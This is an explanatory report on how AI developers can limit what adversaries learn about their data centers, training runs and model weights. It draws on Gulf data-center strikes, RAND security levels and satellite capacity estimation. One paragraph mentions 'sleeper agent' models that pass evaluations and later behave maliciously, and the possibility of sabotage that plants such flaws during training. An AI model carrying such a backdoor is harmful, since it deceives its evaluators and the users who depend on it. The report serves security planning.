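# Limiting what adversaries can observe about AI training runs, model weights and releases

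## What outsiders can observe about an AI developer, and why it matters

Companies that build large AI systems leave traces that outsiders can observe. Their buildings show in satellite photographs, and they use as much electricity as a city, file permits, order chips, advertise jobs and, shortly before a launch, load parts of the new product onto public servers. Each trace is an *indicator*, an observable fact from which an outsider can infer something the developer wants to keep private. A *signature* is a pattern of indicators that occur together so regularly that they identify the activity. For example, a windowless hall with its own substation and rows of cooling units identifies a data center. *Signature management* means removing or weakening the indicators that make up a signature, or making them blend in with their surroundings. Outsiders can learn much of this without spying, through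 *open-source intelligence*, which consists of findings drawn from material anyone can obtain, such as satellite images and permits.

A developer has reason to worry about what adversaries can observe. Adversaries here are hostile intelligence services, thieves, saboteurs and, in wartime, the armed forces that act on the intelligence services' findings. Regulators, auditors, outside evaluators and treaty inspectors are not adversaries. They need to see what a developer is doing, often in more detail than the public does, and the developer can show them in confidence what it withholds from spies. A developer that hid its work from them would be evading oversight, even if it cited security as the reason.

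### From building site to release

Outsiders can observe preparations for an AI model long before training begins, starting with the land for its data center. Large AI data centers need high-capacity grid connections, elaborate cooling and often gigawatts of electricity, and securing the power alone can take years in parts of the United States, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The developer, or a firm working for it, therefore negotiates with a utility, applies for permits, answers objections from neighbors, and orders transformers and chips. The officials and suppliers who see this work have varying obligations to keep it confidential.

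Outsiders can estimate a cluster's computing capacity from its planned power supply before it is built. Analysts often measure capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 AI chips that would provide the same computing capacity. Each H100 needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the rest of the server. Stargate UAE, a cluster that the Emirati firm G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners, is planned to have 1 gigawatt, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That is enough for about a million H100-equivalents. The estimate is rough, because cooling takes part of the power and newer chips get more computation out of each kilowatt, but it gives the order of magnitude.

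The next stage is the *training run*, the weeks or months of computation in which the developer sets the model's parameters from data. The site now uses power and sheds heat around the clock, and data moves in and between buildings. Some information leaks through *side channels*, which are physical or timing effects of computation such as power draw or the size of data packets. These signs don't prove that a run is under way, because chips used to answer customers' questions also draw power. Brookings reports that answering these questions, together with research, appears to take a growing share of computation, though it also cites an analysis that found the trend unclear.

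People give off indicators too. A good run depends on *algorithmic insights*, methods or know-how that let a developer get more capability from the same computation. Staff know these insights, and they change jobs, give talks and socialize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a spy could pick up the leading laboratories' secrets at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He was an insider writing a polemic about the laboratories of that year, and he didn't measure these leaks, but his description is still useful because it shows how secrets can get out without any computer failing.

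At the end of a training run, the developer has the *model weights*, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. The file is hard for outsiders to detect because it needs no building of its own and gives off no heat in storage. They have to use the locations of suitable chips to guess where the copies are, and job titles and organization charts to guess who can access them.

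*Deployment*, putting the model to use, commonly begins inside the company. Staff use the model to write code or help with research, and each request involves *inference*, running a trained model to produce an answer. Outsiders can observe little at this stage. A developer's computers may be busier than its public products would require, employees may drop hints, and invited testers know that a model exists. Public release reveals more. Model names turn up in software and documentation before the announcement, and partners need advance notice. Once the service is live, anyone with an account can measure how long it takes to answer. Brookings notes that inference works best close to users, so a successful product also tends to spread to more sites, along with its weights.

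### Information security and operations security

*Information security* keeps people out of systems, using passwords, encryption, access controls and guards around the machines. *Operations security*, or OPSEC, is the procedure of finding and reducing indicators that reveal sensitive activity, even when each one is unclassified. A burglar has to defeat information security to copy a model's weights, but an analyst who reads a planning application, a supplier's press release and a dozen job advertisements may work out which company will start a large training run next spring, and where, without breaking into any system.

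The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Aschenbrenner objected that laboratories kept secrets on commercial software services that were easy to hack, which engineers can fix. To limit what spreads through talk at parties, he proposed letting fewer people know the secrets. He guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the implementation details of any given breakthrough.

The remedies can also work against each other. If a company posts extra guards at one of its six buildings, it improves information security there but also shows anyone passing by which building matters.

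### What an adversary does with the signals

A thief uses indicators to decide what to steal and when. Brookings lists specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights among the valuables in an advanced data center. An opinion article from the first half of 2025, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that the most dangerous loss would be a finished but unreleased model. A foreign laboratory could run it at once or use it to train smaller, cheaper models with some of the same abilities, a technique called distillation. If that is right, the few indicators of internal use deserve more care than their number suggests, because a thief could learn from them that the model exists while it is still ahead of everything on the market. The article also recalls two cases that did not involve model weights.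 In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of AI designs, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

Knowing when a training run starts and how long it will last would help an adversary sabotage it. The Cipher Brief points to experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models, which pass evaluations by appearing harmless and later behave maliciously. Anyone who wanted to plant such a flaw during training would have to act before the run ended. Cutting off power or cooling would also interrupt a run, but developers save their progress at intervals, so they would probably lose time rather than the model. The article names no state that has sabotaged a training run, and the concern rests on laboratory demonstrations.

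Other governments mostly want to know how far along a rival is. They can count its buildings, chips and researchers and use the count to estimate a lead in months. The Cipher Brief cites experts who at the time put Chinese capabilities seven to ten months behind American ones. These estimates matter because a state that believes it is about to lose a race may threaten sabotage to slow the leader down. They are also less reliable than they look, because they miss algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner extrapolated that American laboratories' secrets could come to be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power. If he was even roughly right, an estimate based on satellite images and power contracts could be off by a factor of ten.

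An attacker who wants to destroy a site needs only its location and a reason to target it over other buildings.

### The strikes on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, early in the war that the United States and Israel had started against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to banks, governments and other companies. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power interruptions and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. According to the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

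To withstand the loss of a data center, AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", physically separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another. The March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. They disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes more than 24 hours of problems for banks, payment platforms and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, because it could no longer restore it. Most customers had moved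 elsewhere by then, some with backups.

Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the US military uses AWS for purposes that include running an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. Iran's stated reason is hard to test because it concerned Bahrain, where Amazon said the drone landed near the site, while the direct hits were in the Emirates.

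The Guards claimed another strike on the Bahrain site on July 21, this time with cruise missiles, and again gave Amazon's work for US military intelligence as the reason, according to *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026), a CNN report carried in Spanish by WTOP News. Iranian state-affiliated media described the same strike as retaliation for an American attack on the Darkhovin nuclear project, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). The Guards said they had destroyed the facility completely, but outsiders could hardly check this because its services had been down for months. By CNN's count in August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the region, one of them in Iran.

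Secrecy could do little to protect these data centers. AWS usually discloses only the regions where its data centers are, not how many it runs, and these were hit anyway. Their guards, fences, cameras and alarms were there to stop intruders, not strikes like these, as the Associated Press pointed out in WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). If Iran's explanation is sincere, it chose the sites because of what it inferred about their customers, and Amazon's share in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract is public knowledge. The sites were general cloud facilities, so the strikes were not an attack on AI training as such, and AWS reported lost customer data, not lost model weights.

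Stargate UAE is closer to the case of a developer with a location to hide. In early April an Iranian military spokesman published a video that threatened the campus if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. The video included satellite imagery of the site and a caption that Small Wars Journal translated as "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the video showed the correct location, which is near an air base that hosts American troops and had not been public. The location was therefore exposed before the first 200 megawatts came online.

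According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the planned 5-gigawatt campus over several locations, instead of building it all on a single site of 26 square kilometers. They are also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors and jamming equipment. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned. All of these measures are designed for an enemy that knows where the buildings are. Brookings doubts that such hardening would withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect a site's power supply.

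Iran's threats continued in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, told state television that Iran would target American data centers and AI sites across the region if attacked again (PressTV, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). He repeated the warning to CNN at the end of November, this time referring to data centers still under construction, where there may be no model to steal or training run to interrupt (WSVN, *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*). He predicted an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929. Stephen N R (2026) replies in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence for destruction on that scale, that Gulf states have shown they can intercept attacks, and that about half the world's data center market will be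 in the United States by 2030. These are good reasons to doubt Rezaei's economic prediction, but weaker reasons to doubt that a drone could reach a particular building in the Gulf, since three AWS sites were damaged in March despite air defenses in the area.

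## Choosing which signals to limit

A developer can't hide every indicator of a large AI project, but it can choose a few facts to protect and then work out which indicators reveal them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (2016) sets out a five-step procedure for this for the US armed forces: list the critical information, analyze the threats, find the vulnerabilities, assess the risks, and apply countermeasures. The procedure doesn't specify what to hide, so two developers could follow it correctly and protect different facts.

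A newer text has apparently replaced the 2016 one. *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a March 2025 chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, omits the 2016 text and lists *Joint Operations Security*, which only holders of a military access card can open. The five steps have changed little over time, though. They appear in *National Operations Security Program*, an older presidential directive, and in control SC-38 of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Defense Department's contract management agency (DCMA) adds a periodic check of whether the measures work. Operations security programs now extend across the executive branch and, where appropriate, to trusted partners, according to *Operations Security*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).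 A private AI developer can use the same procedure, and a government customer can write parts of it into a contract.

### Listing critical information

*Critical information* means the specific facts an adversary needs to plan and act effectively. Many of these facts look trivial to the people who handle them, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want every section of an organization to help list them. At an AI company, the security team would think to list where the weights are stored, but perhaps only the facilities staff know which weekend a new data hall goes live.

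A hypothetical developer rents space in four data centers and plans to start its largest training run so far in one of them in March. Its list of signals to limit might contain the start date, the building, and the names of the engineers who can pause the run. It might leave out the total number of chips the developer owns, because the developer's announcements already reveal it.

The NIST control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense and myctrl.tools both reproduce in part, mentions other candidates, including suppliers, design specifications, users' identities, testing and evaluation protocols, and details of how security controls work. Most of these apply directly to AI. Outside evaluators and regulators may need to see testing protocols in full, so a sensible list records who is entitled to see each item. This keeps measures against spies from accidentally blocking auditors.

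Entries have to be specific. Nobody can protect "our computing strategy", since almost anything the company does might reveal part of it, but an employee can check whether a draft press release reveals the month of the next run. Entries should also be few. The Joint Chiefs call an attempt to deny all information about an activity "seldom cost-effective or realistic". They add that the planning itself needs protection. The list does too, since a spy would want to know which facts a company considers most sensitive.

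### Analyzing the threat

In the second step, planners ask who the adversary is, what it wants, how it collects information, and which partners would share their findings with it. They consider both its most likely actions and the most damaging ones. They also ask what it already knows, because they can no longer protect that information. For example, after Iran published the correct location of the Stargate campus in the Emirates, spending money to hide the site would have achieved little.

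The most widely used scale of attackers for AI companies comes from the research organization RAND. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a system at each level should withstand.

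| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Professional hackers, and capable groups for whom the target has low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by organized criminals and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
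| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the best of which can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

The levels measure how hard it is to copy the weights, not how much outsiders know. A developer could in principle reach SL4 even if the addresses of all its sites were public. The levels do show how much a developer can rely on its security controls.

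In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. She knows the companies, but she called this her own estimate and said the information wasn't public. Laboratories may have improved since then.

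RAND's experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. Public evidence is too incomplete to settle this disagreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that looks only at published cases will therefore underestimate what states can do.

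Limiting signals probably helps most against criminal groups and routine state operations, which choose among many possible targets. Hiding a construction schedule does nothing to stop an amateur who tries the same trick on thousands of computers without studying any of them. A state that has made one laboratory its top priority will keep looking after it loses its first few sources. Insiders are a separate problem because they see much of the critical information in the course of their work.

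### What makes an indicator useful to an analyst

The third step compares an activity's indicators with the adversary's means of collecting them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count something as a *vulnerability* only if the adversary can collect the information, interpret it correctly and act on it in time. A satellite photograph that shows a training run's heat does not help a saboteur who receives it after the run has ended, but it may still help a government that is counting its rival's runs.

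They describe indicators by five characteristics. The first is *signature*, the feature that makes a single indicator stand out, which is a narrower meaning than the word usually has in signature management. It depends on how unusual and how stable the indicator is. A cooling system that only dense AI hardware needs is more unusual than an office lease. If a developer always advertises for machine operators three months before it opens a hall, the indicator is stable, and an analyst can use the next advertisement to predict the next opening.

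*Association* is an indicator's relationship to other information. In the Joint Chiefs' example, an analyst spots equipment for servicing strategic bombers at a fighter base, suspects that bombers are coming, and looks for further signs. An analyst watching AI developers might do the same on learning that a crew known for installing large training clusters has arrived at a building thought to be a storage site. Associations also let analysts fill in what they can't see. If each of a developer's existing campuses has one substation and three halls, an analyst who sees a substation and one hall at a new site will expect two more halls.

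An activity's *profile* is the combination of all its signatures and associations. A training run's profile might begin with chip deliveries and hiring, followed by weeks of steady power use with engineers on call. Someone who has recorded this sequence once can recognize the next run from fewer observations.

*Contrast* is a departure from the usual profile. The Joint Chiefs consider contrasts the most reliable means of detection, because an analyst only has to notice the change, not understand it. If a group of researchers publishes a paper every month for two years and then stops, an outsider knows whom to watch, even without knowing what the group has found. Secrecy produces contrasts easily, especially if a company introduces it all at once.

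The last characteristic is *exposure*, meaning when, how often and for how long an indicator is visible. A crate with a chip supplier's name on it may stand on a loading dock for an hour or a week. An analyst who sees it once, briefly, may forget it or only know what to look for next time, but repeated sightings become part of the profile even before anyone understands them. Exposure is harder to limit on the internet, since a page that was up for an hour may survive in somebody's archive.

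### How weak indicators combine

An analyst who has found several weak indicators has to judge what they amount to together. Probability theory has a rule for this, which is easiest to state in odds. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Each indicator has a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing it if the analyst's suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. If the indicators are independent of one another, then

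posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

where the prior odds are those before the analyst looks at the indicators, and the posterior odds are those afterwards.

Consider the invented developer again, with invented numbers. An analyst suspects that its run will start in March in one particular building, and from general knowledge of the industry she gives this a probability of 10%. She then finds three things:

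- The developer is advertising for night-shift operators at the site. She would expect this in 50% of cases if a run were coming and in 10% if not, so the ratio is 5.
- A supplier has announced a large chip order for an unnamed customer in the region. The probabilities are 60% and 30%, and the ratio is 2.
- The developer's engineers have filled the hotels near the site. Here the probabilities are 60% and 10%, and the ratio is 6.

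The three ratios multiply to 60, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 60 to 9, or a probability of 87%. No indicator would have convinced her alone, since even the hotels would have brought her only to 40%.

If the developer masks only the hotel stays, the remaining ratios multiply to 10, and her probability is 53%. Masking only the job advertisements gives 57%, and masking only the supplier's announcement gives 77%. No single measure brings her back near her starting point, but masking both the hotel stays and the advertisements lowers her probability to 18%.

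The same arithmetic explains why unusual indicators matter so much. To get from 10% to above 50%, an analyst needs a combined ratio of more than 9. One indicator with a ratio of 10 is enough, but she would need four with a ratio of 2 each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise write that an uncommon feature reduces the number of other indicators an analyst has to observe.

The figure of 53% applies if the analyst has no information about the hotels. If she checks them, finds them empty and takes this at face value, she has evidence against a run. She would expect empty hotels in 40% of cases with a run and 90% of cases without one, so her estimate falls to 33%. But if she learns that the engineers have orders not to mention their travel, she may treat the orders as a new indicator. With a ratio of 3, the orders would put her back at 77%, and the developer would have gained little by hiding the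 travel.

Real indicators are seldom independent. The advertisements and the engineers' hotel stays might both result from the opening of a new hall, which the developer could use for a training run or for answering customers' requests. Once the analyst has seen the advertisements, the hotel stays are weaker evidence of a run. Suppose they now have a probability of 75% if a run is coming and 50% if the hall is for something else. Their ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, and the probability of a run given all three indicators is 63% instead of 87%. An analyst who multiplied the original ratios would be overconfident, as would one who counted three newspaper articles based on the same press release as three indicators.

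Correlation makes masking one signal at a time less useful to the developer. Hiding the hotel stays now lowers the probability only from 63% to 53%, because the advertisements already carry most of the same information. The developer has to deal with both signals together or leave both alone. Correlation can also help the analyst. If two events can each be explained innocently but rarely by the same explanation, seeing both is stronger evidence than the separate ratios imply.

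Analysts cannot know these ratios precisely because there have been too few very large training runs to estimate them from. The calculation is therefore more useful for ranking indicators than for predicting what an adversary will believe. Even if a developer can judge only that one signal is much more likely before a run than at other times, and another slightly more likely, it knows which to examine first.

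### Weighing the measures

In the fourth step, planners compare the cost of each possible measure with the harm an adversary could do without it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest that planners ask what happens if they take the measure, if they don't, and if they take it and it fails. They also suggest asking what new indicators the measure would create, since adding camouflage to a building that never had any can reveal that something is about to happen there.

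Accepting the signal should be the most common choice. DCMA points out that countermeasures are meant to reduce risk to an acceptable level, not to avoid it altogether. Accepting a signal takes no money or effort at first and creates no contrast for anyone to notice. But people can accept a risk without ever thinking about it, so the Joint Chiefs require the commander to approve a decision to leave a measure out. In a company, an executive who knows both the project and the threat could approve the decision.

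A developer can sometimes *remove* an indicator completely, which is easiest before the indicator exists. For websites, the Joint Chiefs recommend starting from zero and posting only what the organization needs to, for a definite audience. An AI company could apply this to its job advertisements by not naming the work site until an applicant reaches the interview. Removing something that outsiders are used to seeing is riskier. If a careers page that has listed fifty jobs for years goes blank, the change creates a contrast that outsiders can notice.

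Where removing an indicator is impossible or too conspicuous, the developer can *weaken* it by making it vaguer, briefer or less regular. The Joint Chiefs contrast saying that a unit will leave in the second half of the year with saying that it will leave on October 12 at noon from the local airport. Many AI announcements could lose such detail without becoming false or useless. In the invented case, spreading the engineers over a wider area might cut the ratio of the hotel indicator from 6 to 2, which would leave the analyst's estimate at 69% instead of 87%. Masking the indicator would help more, but spreading the engineers out still lets them do their work.

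*Blending in* leaves an indicator visible but makes it weaker evidence. Military units, for example, follow their normal leave policies before an operation so that nothing looks different. The invented developer could send engineers to all four of its sites throughout the year. If they filled the hotels in 50% of months without a run and 60% of months with one, the ratio would drop to 1.2 and the analyst's estimate would end at 57%. The visits are real, so nobody has to lie about them, and the developer doesn't have to stop anything suddenly. The drawback is that the developer has to pay for extra travel all year, including the months when it has nothing to hide. It also has to begin long before the run, or the first round of visits will stand out too.

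A fourth option is to *delay* the signal until it is no longer useful to an adversary. This suits facts that will become public anyway, such as the start of a run that the company will describe after launch. The Joint Chiefs give the example of the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, which a group of about 30 people planned in Riyadh. Most of the air force headquarters there learned the plan only a few hours before the campaign began. The delay worked, but colleagues had noticed the secrecy and nicknamed the group the "Black Hole". An observer who heard that name would have known where to look for the plan.

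Military commanders can also attack the enemy's sensors or plant false signals, options that a company lacks. False signals from a company could mislead investors and regulators as well as spies.

Secrecy mainly burdens the developer's own staff. Thiergart argues that the strict compartments common in secret American programs would slow AI companies down prohibitively. Among the measures for RAND's two highest levels, the experts disagreed most about those that would burden productivity, collaboration and culture. They were debating the security of weights, but a similar conflict arises over indicators, because an engineer who can't find out when the run starts can't warn anyone that her part won't be ready.

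As part of the fifth step, each measure also needs someone responsible for it and a plan for how it will end. The Joint Chiefs warn that future adversaries can learn from a successful countermeasure if its users expose it afterwards. An AI company could make this mistake by publishing a blog post about how it kept its last model secret.

### Testing with an outside team

The Joint Chiefs assess countermeasures in two ways. *Measures of performance* show whether people carry them out, for example what share of them have completed their training. *Measures of effectiveness* show whether the countermeasures work. One example they give is that the adversary doesn't react. This is a poor guide for an AI developer, because a thief who has learned where the weights are has a strong reason not to reveal it. The developer needs to find out what outsiders can learn without waiting for an adversary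 to react.

American forces do this in two ways. An organization's own staff carry out an *assessment* every year, and outside experts from several disciplines carry out a larger *survey* at least every three years, in which they imitate an adversary's intelligence work. Outsiders help because employees already know the secrets and can't easily judge how much they would have worked out without that knowledge. Three years is a long time in AI, though, so a developer would do better to schedule a test before each very large run, while there is still time to act on the results.

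In the version that suits a private company best, the team tries to reconstruct the program from public material alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff quote a claim that public sources supply at least 80% of the information about an enemy, from a document that British police found on a suspected terrorist's computer in 2000. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the figure has no obvious meaning, but the document shows that at least one adversary planned to start with public sources.

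The developer should ask the team questions based on its list of critical information, without showing the team the answers. These include which building the next large run will take place in, which month it will start, how much computing capacity it will use, and who can access the weights. For each answer, the team should give a probability, the supporting evidence and the date that evidence became available. It should also say whether it noticed any attempt at concealment, since the Joint Chiefs expect assessors to look for security measures that create indicators of their own.

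A test fails when the team gives a correct and confident answer about an item on the list early enough for an adversary to use it. This follows the definition of a vulnerability, so the test doesn't fail if the team works out how many chips the company owns and the company has accepted that outsiders know the number. A test can also pass even though the team has learned something damaging. A team that narrows the possible buildings down to two hasn't answered the question, but it has nearly all the information a saboteur needs.

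The company should decide before the test how much confidence is too much, which depends on what the adversary would do with the answer. A hacker who can try five companies at once may act on a probability of 20%, while a government considering a missile strike would presumably want more. The company should also give a lucky guess less weight than a deduction. To tell them apart, it can ask other specialists the same questions before they have seen anything about this company. If they put the March start at 10% and the team puts it at 53%, the public material has multiplied the odds by about ten, whether or not the team's answer is right.

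The Joint Chiefs advise assessors to make clear that they aren't inspectors and not to give grades. Employees who expect punishment will say less about their own mistakes, such as revealing too much in a conference talk. The team's report deserves as much protection as the list, because it explains in detail how to learn the company's most sensitive facts.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Even if a few specialists with a web browser can't find the answer in a few weeks, an intelligence service might, because it may have built up a profile of the company over years of watching it. It may also have an informant at a supplier, or access to somebody's email. Military surveys imitate some of these advantages by monitoring telephones and radio and examining computer networks, and a company could let a team examine its systems. But no team will reproduce everything a state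 can do. RAND expects the most capable states to have methods that outside experts don't know about, and cites cases in which they used new techniques years or decades before others discovered them.

A private source also makes the public material more valuable. In the invented case, an analyst who started at 10% reached 53% with the hotel stays masked. An intelligence service whose informant had already raised its estimate to 50% would reach 91% using the same two remaining indicators, the job advertisements and the supplier's announcement.

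## Data centers seen from above

An outside team that tests a developer's secrecy would probably start with satellite images, because a company can't keep satellites from passing over a building even if its staff never talk about it. Commercial images are also cheap by a spy agency's standards, at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Even the free images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have a resolution of ten meters per pixel, show land clearing and new buildings. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an analyst gets many chances to look before the first training run.

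Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of 96 large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* explains how it makes these estimates, and an intelligence service could follow the same steps with better cameras.

### Finding the building

The search usually starts with text, such as company announcements, news reports and social media posts. After Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through images of the county for a large area of freshly cleared land. They found one with suitable buildings, whose design matched that of an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Other sites turn up by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it hadn't known about.

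The analyst then has to rule out warehouses and factories, which can be just as large and flat. An AI data center is distinguished by its combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators along its sides, and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a big building with only trucks and loading areas at its edges is probably a warehouse.

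The Federation doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch usually has a place name before it searches, which is consistent with this view. Even a county name is therefore sensitive, because a supplier that mentions it in a press release may give an analyst enough information to find the site.

### From fans to chips

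Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the site has to remove, so the amount of cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team relies on cooling because it often has little direct information about power.

The analyst first identifies the type of equipment. A *cooling tower* releases heat from warm water into the air and has one or more fans several meters across. An *air-cooled chiller* is a long box that blows air over coils of refrigerant, with many small fans on top. The analyst can recognize the main features of a site in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters, but needs 30 centimeters or better to count the fans on each unit.

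Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where *IT power* is the electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the power of the whole site, Epoch multiplies the result by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

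One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) from these figures. A permit for the building lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two results match closely, but the comparison tests only the cooling estimate, not the steps that follow.

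To estimate the number of chips from a building's power, an analyst needs to know what kind of chips it holds. Epoch infers this from records of which company owns which chips and from when the building opened. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the power used by servers and network equipment, and converts the result into H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' peak speed with the H100's.

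A mistake in an early step, such as identifying the cooling equipment, can make the final estimate badly wrong. Epoch's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how a site runs its equipment. Where Epoch had another figure to compare, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had used the same reference data to tune the model, so these comparisons are weaker evidence of its accuracy than a test on new data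 would be.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, at about 1 kilowatt each, needs about 100 MW of IT power. Each of the Omaha towers removes about 30 MW of heat, so a site with the same design would need about four of them. If an analyst counts the towers correctly and estimates 100 MW, Epoch's factor of 1.4 gives a range of 71 to 140 MW, or 71,000 to 140,000 H100-equivalents. There is a one-in-five chance that the true power lies outside that range.

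The range is wider if the analyst doesn't know the chip type. On Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, needs about 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about 0.8. Using both ratios widens the range to between 56,000 and 173,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips will widen it further. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will grow from 237 to 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity rises from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. The site would then need only about 0.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

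Other evidence can narrow the range again. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, some based on reported power and others on cooling or chips. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. For Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expectation of 300 MW.

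A government can use overhead imagery to tell whether a rival has built a 100 MW or a 1,000 MW site, but not to detect that a developer has added 10% more chips.

### How much of the world's capacity analysts have found

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

In November 2025 the figure was about 15%, and people have since described that number in different ways. 404 Media introduced it with a remark about the fraction of the world's data centers on Epoch's map, although the sentence it quoted from Epoch was about computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat it as a share of 20.2 million chips. The numbers behind it are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025): 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly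 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received over several years. The 15% is therefore a share of computing capacity, not of buildings or individual chips. (The rounded inputs give nearly 17%.)

The capacity missing from the database isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, knows the United States best, and with some exceptions leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. An intelligence service with other priorities would miss different sites.

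### What thermal images add

An ordinary photograph can show a site's cooling equipment but not whether it is running. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers such images better for monitoring construction than operations, when little may change outside except the cars in the parking lot. A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so it can show which chillers and transformers are in use.

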